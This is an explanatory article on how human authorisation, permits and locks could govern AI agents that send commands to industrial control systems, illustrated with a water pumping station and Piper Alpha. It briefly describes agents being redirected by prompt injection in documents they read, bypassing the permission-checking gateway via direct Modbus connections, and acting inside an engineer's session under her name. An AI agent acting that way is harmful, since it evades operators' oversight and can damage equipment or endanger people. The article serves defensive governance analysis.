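# Staged human authorisation for AI agents acting on industrial control systems

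## How industrial plants are controlled and where an AI agent comes in

Staged human authorisation is a way of governing an AI agent that acts on industrial equipment. It divides the agent's task into bounded stages, and a person must approve each stage before it begins. An AI agent here means software that uses an AI model to choose actions, such as querying a database or sending a command to a pump, and carries them out through tools. The equipment is part of an industrial control system, which consists of the controllers, networks and operator screens that run the physical processes in a water works, power grid or chemical plant, for example. Engineers also call this operational technology, or OT, to distinguish it from office IT.

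Industrial sites have long managed dangerous work with written permits, personal locks on isolated equipment and formal handovers of control. These procedures were designed for work done by people. In 2025 and 2026, vendors began connecting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to the software that runs plants. It is unclear whether the existing procedures can also govern an AI system's actions, such as opening a valve.

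### A small pumping station

Take a station that pumps drinking water from a storage tank into a town's main. The duty pump, P-101, normally runs, and the standby pump, P-102, starts if P-101 fails. Water leaves through a control valve, and a sensor beyond the valve measures the pressure in the main. The sensor sends its signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors.

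One of the programs in the PLC is a pressure controller, labelled PIC-12 on the station's drawings. Its setpoint, or target pressure, is 8.0 bar. Several times a second, PIC-12 compares the measured pressure with the setpoint, then opens the valve a little if the pressure is low or closes it a little if the pressure is high. Engineers approved this logic when they commissioned the station, and nobody approves the individual valve movements.

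The operator monitors the pressure, the valve position and the state of both pumps on a screen, where she can also enter commands. Some protections work independently of her judgement. An interlock is built-in logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. For example, P-101 cannot start while the tank is nearly empty, because running dry would wreck the pump. A safety instrumented system is a separate automatic system, with its own sensor and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement reaches a danger limit. At this station, it stops both pumps when the pressure reaches 10 bar, whatever PIC-12 is doing.

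### One write, from screen to valve

A write is a command that changes a setpoint, an operating mode or the state of equipment, whereas a read only fetches a value. Suppose evening demand is rising and the operator wants to raise the pressure to 8.4 bar. She opens PIC-12 on her screen, types the number and confirms. The screen passes the request to a gateway, the server between the screens and the controllers. The gateway checks that her account may change this value, logs the change and translates it into a message in an industrial protocol such as Modbus. A basic Modbus write message holds little more than an address in the controller's memory and the number to put there. The PLC stores 8.4. On its next cycle, PIC-12 calculates that the pressure is 0.4 bar too low and opens the valve, and the pressure rises over the following seconds.

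The command no longer carried the operator's name when it reached the PLC, which is common with older equipment. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes legacy hardware as designed for isolated sites, with limited authentication and no encryption. In a station like this one, the gateway is the only place where permission can be checked.

The protections further down do not make up for a missing check. A setpoint of 9.5 bar would not trigger the interlock, which depends on the tank level, or the safety system, which trips at 10 bar. PIC-12 would hold the pressure at 9.5 bar while old pipes across the town began to leak. Interlocks and safety systems stop particular dangers that an engineer foresaw, but they do not check whether anyone had permission to send the command.

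Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort the parts of a control system into levels, from field devices up to the office network. The table compares the pumping station with the version of the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance issued by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with eight partner agencies.

| Level | What sits there | At the pumping station | Typical AI uses |
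|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Pressure sensor, P-101, P-102, control valve | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that runs PIC-12 | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software (SCADA) | Operator screen, gateway | Early warning of equipment faults |
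| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, data archives | Archive of past pressures and pump hours | Predicting maintenance needs, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Work orders, purchasing | Language models and agents for business workflows, threat detection |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. For authorisation, the level where an agent's software runs matters less than the lowest level its commands can reach. An agent that runs on an office laptop but can send PIC-12 a new setpoint is acting on level 1.

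### Where an agent can enter

In the most limited arrangement, the agent can only read stored or live data. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant works this way. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it uses language models to advise operators of developing problems, and in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. A bad prediction can mislead the operator, but the agent cannot move a valve itself. If the agent also proposes a setpoint, such as 7.6 bar overnight to cut leakage, the operator still decides whether to enter it, and the write goes out under her account.

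An agent can also draft controller code, which an engineer still has to load. In December 2026 Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on a computer inside the plant, with no outside connection and with access only to what an approved task requires. Loading code is a bigger decision than confirming a setpoint, because the engineer who loads a new version of PIC-12 approves everything that version will do, including in conditions that nobody tested, and a mistake in the code repeats on every cycle.

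The agent can also make writes itself through the gateway, usually using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a language-model application call outside tools. Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* announced an MCP connector for Ignition, the company's SCADA software. The module comes with no tools, so users supply scripts, describe them so the model can choose among them, and give their AI application a key to the gateway. An agent can therefore write only if the site exposes a script that allows it. A third-party developer, nodeblue-ai, offers another Ignition connector that keeps live writes off until the user enables them, with a warning that they can actuate real equipment. *Modbus MCP Server*, an open-source package, connects agents directly to Modbus devices. An agent using it could bypass the gateway, which is the only part of the pumping station that checks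 permissions.

Finally, an agent may work inside a session that an engineer has already opened. It clicks and types as she would, and the gateway logs its actions under her name. There are no product launches or counts to show how common this is, but Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a systems integrator, report that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools on their own, often without clear rules for how those tools may interact with critical systems.

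### Three kinds of AI

Different kinds of AI in a plant pose very different problems of permission. A fixed predictive model takes a known set of inputs and returns a known kind of output. The German company Evonik Oxeno runs such models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported in November 2026 that the models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review each recommendation before adjusting anything, and automatic transfer to the control system is still in development. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after a dashboard based on the models was introduced, and the product stayed within specification.

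A learned controller goes further and moves the equipment itself. It is trained on one process, usually in simulation. Such controllers already run parts of working plants. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes their use in one unit of that plant. Engineers decide beforehand which few outputs the controller can change, so they know what they are approving even if they cannot follow its reasoning.

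That knowledge is lost with a general agent that runs on a language model. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and a list of tools, then works out which tools to use and in what order. Given enough tools, an agent at the pumping station could trim PIC-12, swap the duty and standby pumps, widen an alarm limit and close the maintenance ticket. A manager who approves its installation has therefore not approved any particular action. One good result also doesn't guarantee the next. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different responses, and *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the same variability among the limits of its own production-planning agents. Developers can reduce the randomness, which makes repeat runs more alike but doesn't show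 how the agent will handle a situation it has not met. A stray or malicious sentence in a document the agent reads can also redirect it, which is known as prompt injection.

Language models can still perform some control tasks. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model adjusted two heaters on a laboratory rig to hold a target average temperature under persistent disturbances. It performed about as well as PID control, the standard method that a loop like PIC-12 uses. Vyas and Mercangöz also generated 180 abstract maps of plant states and asked models for a route from a fault back to normal operation. Two OpenAI models found a valid route every time, within five rounds of automatic correction. These tests were a bench experiment and a planning puzzle, and the results depended on the corrections.

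Field practice looks less careful. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review of language models in manufacturing, found that none of the manufacturing studies it tabulated reported formal safety verification of the model's output before execution. It also notes that most factory scheduling and transport tasks need decisions within milliseconds to seconds, and language models are typically an order of magnitude slower. If process control is similar, an agent is a poor replacement for PIC-12 but a much more plausible one for the person who changes its setpoint. Existing site procedures regulate that person's authority.

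### How far deployment has gone

By early December 2026 companies were selling many industrial agents, mostly to support the industrial process rather than control it. IoT Analytics' *Mid 2026 industrial AI pulse check* (2026), from a market-research firm, counted 29 agentic products at that year's Hannover Messe trade fair. Of these, 72% were already on sale, and the leading use was maintenance and troubleshooting. The autumn's launches had a similar focus. Emerson (2026) added agents to its process-simulation and refinery-planning software, and Rockwell Automation announced a platform for engineering tasks, due on sale in early 2027. Rockwell's figure that a third of manufacturing operations are "AI-augmented" covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many use agents with write access.

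Products are on sale, but Krans and Idzikowski wrote in July 2026 that most industrial deployments were still in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor conditions and flag anomalies for a person to review. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry* and placed the companies' production use on the lower levels, 1 to 3, of a six-level maturity scale. The study covered software engineering, where mistakes are usually easier to undo than in a chemical plant, so it would be surprising if plant control had moved faster.

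The most prominent trial of an agent that acts took place at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept with Honeywell in live production, according to WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026). Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, an article from Honeywell, says that the agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Honeywell (2026) introduced the product in June and planned to sell it from the third quarter. In November, WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) still described the Ruwais project as a completed proof of concept, and gains such as an efficiency increase of up to 20% as potential. The trial is evidence that a large operator will let an agent act on a live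 process, but it doesn't establish that the agent was a language model, because Honeywell's announcement refers only to "AI models".

There is less public evidence on language models with write access. At Hannover Messe, the automation company Beckhoff demonstrated one that turned an engineer's typed commands into real machine motion. The most likely example of everyday use is at New Belgium Brewing in Colorado, where a language model receives data from a centrifuge and can trigger small adjustments through the SCADA system, within limits that people set. IoT Analytics says this is a real installation, not a proof of concept, but its account is based on a vendor's presentation and gives no figures for how often the system writes or how often those writes are wrong.

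Elsewhere, vendors hold back capabilities they already advertise. Honeywell's platform for buildings, a lower-risk setting than a process plant, has an autonomous mode that the company has not switched on. Its chief technology officer told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, that people would stay in the loop for probably two to three years. ETN reports that in Finland, the IT company Advania knows of no industrial site where AI changes the plant's network without human approval. That example concerns network management, but it shows similar caution.

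### Permission, and three positions on it

Authentication proves who an actor is, and authorisation permits that actor to do a particular thing. When the operator raised the pressure to 8.4 bar, her password authenticated her, and the gateway authorised the write because its rules allow her account to change PIC-12's setpoint. The sample configuration in Inductive Automation's instructions offers every tool in the test project to any authenticated client. The instructions also explain how to offer only named tools, but a site that skips this step checks little beyond the client's identity. A different problem arises when an agent works inside an engineer's session, because the gateway correctly authenticates the engineer but then lets the agent use a permission that the site gave to her.

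Three positions compete over what an agent's authorisation should look like.

- Agents only advise: the agent may read data and recommend, and a person issues every write.
- People approve each stage: the agent may write, but only within a stage that a named person has approved, and it stops at the end of that stage until someone approves the next.
- People approve limits: they set an operating envelope, meaning ranges, rates of change and conditions, and the agent acts freely inside it without asking again.

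## The case for keeping AI agents to advice

If agents only advise, a site needs no new kind of permission. At the pumping station, an agent might suggest 7.6 bar overnight, and the operator would weigh that against what she knows about the town's demand. If she agreed, she would make the change herself, which the site has already trained and authorised her to do.

The best argument for keeping agents to advice is that a site can enforce it without trusting the agent. If the agent has no route for sending commands and it misreads an instruction or follows a malicious sentence in a maintenance report, the worst result is bad advice on a screen. The other two positions let the agent write to the control system, so they depend on software to check every write correctly, and the PLC itself often accepts writes without checking them.

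CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. An agent with write access could move a setpoint, misjudge how the pressure responds and move the setpoint again several times while the operator is on the phone. If the operator has to enter each value herself, the agent's mistakes can reach the plant only as fast as she enters them.

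Limiting agents to advice may also sacrifice little of the benefit. Evonik's 6% steam saving came from a process in which operators still made every adjustment, and Honeywell's pilots gave operators several minutes' warning without acting on the plant. Both figures come from the companies involved, and neither shows how much more an agent with write access would have achieved. Still, they suggest that advice can capture a good part of the benefit. If so, only the remaining benefit can justify write access.

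### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

The most authoritative support for this position is guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. They encourage "push-based" designs, in which a computer inside the plant sends selected data to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back into the plant. At the pumping station, the archive could send the latest pressures and pump hours to an office server over a one-way link, with a staging area where staff can audit what leaves.

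A push-based design is stricter than giving the agent a read-only account on the gateway, because it gives the agent's computer no connection into the plant's network. A read-only account needs such a connection, and an intruder who took over the computer could use it to look for something writable.

Recommendations then reach the control system through people, and CISA suggests putting them through the site's existing change-management process. This usually starts with a written request that gives the reason for a change and a way to reverse it. Someone else reviews the request, and an authorised person approves it before work starts. The process suits a proposal to widen an alarm limit, but it suits routine setpoint changes less well, because an operator who may already move PIC-12 from 8.0 to 8.4 bar on her own judgement would not normally file a request to do so. Each site has to decide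 which recommendations need a review and which ones operators may act on at once.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of the plant without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays in the AI's responses. Any process that uses AI should also be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation, and the site should set performance thresholds for doing so. At the pumping station, PIC-12 keeps working whether or not the agent is running, but it would also keep the last setpoint it received, so the fallback needs a safe setpoint too. Without one, if the agent's server failed at 3 a.m., the overnight 7.6 bar would still be in force when the town woke up, unless the operator remembered to raise it.

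The guidance does not ban active control. The agencies discuss AI that updates control logic while the plant runs, and recommend that a person step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. In its summary, NSA (2025), one of the co-authors, recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", a narrower requirement than human approval of every command. A site that approved an agent's work stage by stage could reasonably claim to follow the guidance.

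The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is unclear which decisions this covers. A site might not class raising PIC-12 to 9.5 bar as a safety decision, even though it could damage old pipes across the town. The guidance is also voluntary.

### Laws that already require people

US nuclear regulation is much stricter. Section 50.54 of the federal rules on reactors, 10 CFR Part 50, sets conditions that apply to every operating licence for a power reactor. According to the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, three paragraphs on operators work as follows:

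- Under paragraph (i), the company that runs the plant may not let anyone manipulate the controls except a licensed operator or senior operator, apart from limited exemptions.
- Under paragraph (j), other equipment that may affect the reactor's power or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away) may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.
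- Under paragraph (k), a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is operating.

The eCFR defines "controls" narrowly, as apparatus that directly affects reactivity or power level when someone manipulates it.

Paragraph (i) comes close to legally limiting AI agents to advice on moving control rods. But its drafters were thinking about people, and reactors have long had automatic systems that act without an operator, most obviously to shut the reactor down. The paragraph's wording does not settle whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would treat an agent as an unlicensed operator or as new plant automation that needs its own safety review. Paragraph (j) is looser. Under it, an agent might be allowed to adjust a pump that feeds water to the reactor if the operator at the controls knew about the action and agreed to it, which is closer to staged approval than to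 advice.

The NRC has started to relax these requirements for new designs. Its Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2026). *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as a voluntary alternative route to a licence. Part 53 still allows only licensed people to operate the controls (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*). For other equipment that may affect power, a licensed person need only be monitoring the plant's conditions, whereas Part 50 requires that person's consent.

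Part 53 drops even the monitoring requirement during load following, when a reactor raises and lowers its output to match electricity demand. The plant must then have a way to immediately refuse any request that would threaten safe operation. A licensed person can do this, but so can an automated control system or an automatic protection system with more cautious setpoints than usual.

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, for very small reactors, would go further by permitting off-site or autonomous operation and adjusting staffing rules for designs in which operators do less. One licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors, according to POWER Magazine. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a wider, 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that the NRC also proposed in July 2026. Neither proposal appears to have become law by late October. That month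 the NRC finalised a rule on the use of test data from demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major change to the NRC's reactor rules under a 2025 presidential order. Existing plants therefore still seem to operate under paragraphs (i) to (k).

Nuclear law is good evidence that a regulator can require a qualified person at the controls for decades, but weaker evidence that dangerous equipment always needs one, because the NRC is now tying the operator's role to how much a design depends on human action to stay safe. A chemical plant or water works that wanted to follow the NRC's approach would have to show how much the safety of its own process depends on human action.

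The EU's AI Act covers many more industries and demands less of each. Its Annex III lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. According to AI Tech Connect's *What changed*, these include safety components for critical infrastructure such as water, gas, electricity and road traffic. Two articles of the Act divide oversight between the company that supplies the system and the company that uses it.

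Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Article 26 applies to the user, which for the pumping station is the water company. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the supplier's instructions, and monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier.

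Neither article requires a person to issue each command. An agent that changed PIC-12's setpoint by itself could comply if a competent operator was watching and could stop it. The Act's high-risk category also does not depend on whether a system advises or controls. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. An AI that only monitors for dangerous surges could therefore be high-risk, while an agent that changes setpoints to save energy might not be, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

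These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the start date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a machine. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and both articles are in those sections. The Act also largely exempts systems in use before the start date unless their design changes significantly, and postponing that date gives operators longer to install exempt systems. An agent that a private water company installs in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the oversight duties for years.

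### Three objections

One objection is that an operator who copies whatever the agent recommends provides little oversight. If she receives 40 recommendations a day and the first 39 are sensible, she has little reason to work through the fortieth from scratch, and she may stop looking closely at any of them. She would then be approving decisions that the agent had in effect made, and she would take the blame for them.

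A model that rarely misses a fault can still give mostly false warnings. CISA tells operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real faults occur. For example, a model might detect 90% of pump faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of healthy days. If a real fault develops on 1 day in 100, then over 1,000 days the model will detect 9 of the 10 faults and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its warnings will be genuine. An operator who has learned this from experience will be inclined to dismiss the next warning.

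People who favour keeping agents to advice can answer that the site should give her an independent way to check the agent's advice. CISA suggests training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors and their own senses. At the pumping station, that could mean reading a gauge on the main that the agent does not use. In ETN's report on Finnish industry, Timo Lindfors of Advania says sites want to know what the AI proposes, why, and at what risk before anyone acts on it. He adds that many critical sites already have a second expert check changes made by people, and he wants equivalent control for AI.

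These measures help, but the agent's explanation can contain the same mistake as its recommendation, and CISA considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial use. A more modest but stronger argument is that advice-only limits what the agent can reach and how fast it can act, even when the operator follows its advice without thinking. The agent can't write to the PLC at 3 a.m. while nobody is at the desk, or change 30 setpoints in a second. A person has to make each change, which has some value even if she doesn't think about it.

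Another objection rests on CISA's warning that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed. Suppose the agent has chosen the station's overnight pressure for two years, and its server fails on the night a main bursts. The operator may no longer know which setpoint to enter, because she has had no practice in working it out.

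Limiting the agent to advice does not prevent operators from losing skills, but letting it act would probably make the loss worse. An operator who enters every change still sees what changed and watches the pressure respond. CISA lists this as a benefit of keeping people involved, because it maintains training that is critical in an emergency. It cites no measurements of how quickly skills fade under either arrangement, so the size of the difference is unknown.

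Regulators and companies can require operators to practise. Under Section 50.54, a nuclear plant must have a requalification programme for its operators and may not reduce the programme's scope without the NRC's authorisation. A water company could adopt a lighter version, with regular shifts with the agent switched off. It could also have operators write down their own setpoints before seeing the agent's, which would take only a few seconds and give the site a running record of whether their judgement was getting worse.

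The hardest objection to answer is that some savings depend on frequent small adjustments. If an agent recommended a change to one setpoint every five minutes, the operator would have to make 96 entries in an eight-hour shift. With 20 such loops she would have to make 1,920, or one every 15 seconds, and would have no time to consider any of them. The site would either give up the savings or have her copy values from one computer to another, which would be slow and expensive. She might also be tempted to let the agent use her session, which would defeat the purpose of keeping it to advice.

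One answer is that plants already handle frequent adjustments by approving them in advance, as engineers did with PIC-12's logic. The agent could therefore recommend a day's schedule of setpoints, such as 7.6 bar from midnight and 8.2 bar from 6 a.m., and the operator could approve it once and load it into the PLC. She would see every value before any took effect.

This works when the agent can plan ahead, but not when the best setting depends on something unpredictable, such as the quality of the next delivery of raw material. An engineer could replace the schedule with a formula, but then people would be approving a rule without having seen its results, which is close to approving limits. The case for advice-only is therefore strongest for decisions that arise a few times a day and weakest for continuous optimisation.

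### What would show that the rule is too strict or too loose

A site can collect much of the relevant evidence while its agent is still only advising. It can log each recommendation, what the operator did and what happened next. If the operator accepts nearly everything, and a later review finds that what she did instead of the rejected suggestions worked no better, her check is adding little. If the site also lost savings while waiting for her to respond, the advice-only rule is probably too strict for that task.

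A clean record is less reassuring than it looks, though. If each of an agent's *n* recommendations has the same independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that none is harmful is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which serves as an upper limit for *p*. After 3,000 harmless recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that began writing to the control system every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would make a harmful write about every three and a half days.

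To be fairly sure of no more than one harmful write a year, the site would need about 315,000 recommendations without a harmful one. At 40 a day, that would take more than 21 years. It may need even longer, because errors tend to cluster in unusual conditions that don't occur in a quiet year. Simulation can supply more cases, but they are useful only if the simulator behaves like the plant when something goes wrong.

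The case for relaxing the rule is therefore stronger where mistakes are easy to reverse. Lindfors expects companies to start AI on tasks whose effects they can contain, and to loosen the limits as those tasks go well. He also thinks an AI should be able to undo its own bad decisions before it may make changes on its own. That standard suits a network setting or a small trim to PIC-12. No command can undo a burst main or a spoiled batch, so the case for limiting AI to advice is stronger where either could happen.

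Evidence could also show that an advice-only rule is too loose. A training team could show operators known bad recommendations on a simulator and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had no AI advice. If the advised group made dangerous choices more often, the advice itself would be a hazard, even with the agent kept away from the gateway. The site might then show only measurements during start-ups and emergencies, or require a second person to reach a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Poor results on the shifts without the agent would be another warning, because the site's fallback to manual operation depends on someone there still being able to run the station.

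## The case for approval stage by stage: permits, locks and named owners

If a site finds it too strict to limit the agent to advice, it can let the agent send commands, with a person approving each stage. The argument for this is largely that sites already manage much riskier work than changing a setpoint, such as cutting into a pipe that held acid an hour earlier, by requiring signatures and locks between stages.

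### A permit from request to cancellation

A permit to work is a document that authorises specific people to do a specific job on specific equipment, for a set time and under set precautions. According to *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), most work needs only ordinary instructions. Permits are for jobs such as welding, entering a vessel, or work that requires isolating equipment from its power supply or pipework.

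The standard British reference is HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), usually called HSG250. The table applies its sequence to an example job, in which a fitter has to replace the shaft seal on P-101 while P-102 supplies the town. Sites differ in who signs the early steps.

| Step | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The maintenance supervisor describes the job and identifies the pump | Requester |
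| Hazard assessment | A competent person lists the dangers, such as trapped pressure or an unexpected start, and the precautions | Assessor |
| Isolation | An electrician opens P-101's circuit breaker and an operator closes the valves on either side of the pump | Whoever made each isolation |
| Issue | The issuer confirms that the isolations are in place and sets an expiry time | Issuer |
| Acceptance | The fitter in charge confirms that he understands the hazards and has explained them to his crew | Acceptor |
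| Work | The crew replaces the seal and does nothing outside the permit | Nobody, unless a new shift takes over |
| Suspension | If a part is missing, the crew stops and records the condition of the pump | Acceptor and issuer |
| Hand-back | The fitter declares the work finished and the issuer checks it | Acceptor, then issuer |
| Cancellation | After a successful test, the issuer closes the permit and the pump returns to service | Issuer |

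Other organisations use different titles for similar roles. Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work (PTW) procedure* (2026) has a job requester, an authorised issuing officer and an asset owner, who can appoint a delegate. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Permit to Work* (2020), the manager who owns the task must make sure that someone has assessed the risks before requesting a permit, and a sanctioning officer then decides whether to issue it. The person who wants the work done therefore has to convince someone else that it is safe to start.

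The order of the signatures also matters. The issuer signs after the electrician has opened the breaker, and so confirms the present state of the pump as well as the plan. When the fitter reports that he has finished, P-101 stays out of service until the issuer has checked the work and seen the pump tested. Under HSG250, a suspended permit remains live, because the isolations may still be needed and the pump may be in pieces even if the crew has gone home.

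A permit is mainly a way for people to tell each other what is happening. HSE warns that issuing one "does not, by itself, make a job safe". A permit cannot prevent an operator who hasn't seen it from starting P-101 while the fitter has his hand in the casing.

### How a lock works

Lockout deals with that danger by disconnecting the equipment and securing it with locks held by the people at risk. The main American rule is 29 CFR 1910.147, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), employers must use locks on equipment that can be locked unless they can show that warning tags would fully protect workers.

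OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the text of the rule, sets out a fixed sequence. Applied to P-101, it runs as follows:

1. The fitter finds out what kinds of energy the pump holds, how much, and how to control them.
2. He shuts the pump down in the normal way.
3. He opens the breaker and closes the valves that isolate the pump.
4. He puts his own lock on each of them.
5. He releases any stored energy, such as water trapped under pressure in the casing.
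6. He verifies the isolation, typically by pressing the start button and checking that nothing happens.

He may open the pump only after that. His lock must identify him and be strong enough that removing it takes something like bolt cutters. Nobody may use the lock for any other purpose.

When several people work on the pump, one authorised employee takes primary responsibility for the group, but each worker still needs a personal lock. A common method is to put the keys to the breaker and valve locks in a box. Every worker then adds a lock to the box, so nobody can reach the keys until all the workers have removed their locks, which in effect gives each of them a veto over restarting the pump. SLAC's *Control of Hazardous Energy* (2026), the lockout rules of a US physics laboratory, forbids working under another worker's lock.

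If the work continues into the next shift, OSHA requires an orderly transfer of protection between outgoing and incoming workers. Before anyone restores power, the authorised employees must inspect the equipment and check that everyone is clear. Each worker then removes their own lock.

If the worker who applied a lock is unavailable, the employer may have someone else remove it, but only under a procedure that the employer has already written down and trained people to follow. OSHA requires the employer to verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact him, and ensure that he knows the lock has been removed before he resumes work there. Neither urgent production nor a manager's seniority is a ground for removing another worker's lock. SLAC has a separate form for authorising such a removal.

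These rules work because an open breaker cuts power to the motor. The motor cannot run even if the operator presses start, the PLC malfunctions or an agent keeps sending commands. The lock blocks a mistaken command even if nobody recognises the mistake. A stop command from the operator's screen gives much weaker protection because it only changes a value in the PLC, and the next write can change it back. OSHA therefore does not count push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices as means of isolation.

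A tag hangs on the breaker, as a lock does, and warns people not to close it. Like a permit, it works only if everyone who could start the pump reads and obeys it. OSHA notes that a tag provides no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security. A lock provides that restraint but gives almost no information about why it is there. Someone who finds one on P-101 learns whom to ask, but not that the seal is missing. Sites that use permits and locks together therefore have both a physical restraint and a written reason for it.

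### Piper Alpha

The best-known failure of a permit system happened on 6 July 1988 on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 110 miles from Aberdeen. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable hydrocarbon liquid. Pump B was running and pump A was on standby. Most of this account comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses the report of Lord Cullen's public inquiry.

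Pump A was out of service for maintenance on its motor, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. Under a separate permit, another crew had removed a pressure relief valve from the pump's discharge pipework for testing. They covered the opening with a blind flange (a blank metal plate) but fitted it only loosely. Someone standing at the pump could not easily see the plate.

The crew had not refitted the valve by the end of the day shift. They lacked lifting gear, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a process-safety journal, and left the job for the next day instead of working overtime. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff the state of the work.

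The shift handover took place at around 18:00, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety*. The two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve. Nobody had recorded the valve in the control room or maintenance logs either. The permits for the two jobs did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office.

Later that evening pump B failed, and the night shift needed the standby, pump A, to keep production going. They knew only about the permit for the pump repair, so they had pump A returned to service. The loose flange leaked and the vapour ignited. The inquiry estimated that the first leak was most likely as little as 30 kg of condensate over 30 seconds, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin.

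The explosion ruptured oil lines, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with 2 rescuers. Smoke killed 81 people in the crew quarters, where they were waiting for instructions but received none.

This account is the inquiry's best reconstruction, because the sea and the fire left little physical evidence and none of the platform's senior managers survived. Published summaries also differ on details. The Center for Chemical Process Safety describes two permits, whereas SPE counts three jobs on the pump and says the night shift knew about two of them. The Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that the overhaul of pump A had not yet begun. If so, the night shift's decision looks more understandable, because as far as they knew, nobody had taken the pump apart.

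The permit system failed at several points. The suspended permit did not keep the pump out of use, because the people deciding whether to start it didn't know the permit existed. They should have learned of it at the handover and from the logs. Even before that evening, operations staff often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the job, and supervisors often left permits on a desk at the end of a shift, although the procedure required them to return each one in person. Cullen later recalled his finding that the system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

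Managers had also received warnings. Cullen recalled an earlier fatal accident in which a night shift improvised during a lifting job without an additional permit, after the day shift had failed to pass on information. The company's board of inquiry did not examine the quality of the handover. In the year of the disaster, a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about permits at corporate headquarters. Management did not independently review the system and took the absence of bad news as proof that it was working. Hansard (1990) records that John Wakeham, then energy secretary, repeated the criticism that managers had been too easily satisfied about safety when he presented the report to Parliament.

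If the valve crew had put their own lock on pump A's breaker, the night shift would have had to find out whose it was before restarting the pump. But OSHA's group lockout procedure, which dates from after the disaster and doesn't cover British platforms, requires each worker to remove his lock when he stops working on the equipment. The valve crew had stopped for the night, and the unfinished job still needed protection. Administrative locks, which hold equipment in a given condition for operational reasons, can provide it. SLAC's rules allow them, although staff may not rely on them alone to protect workers.

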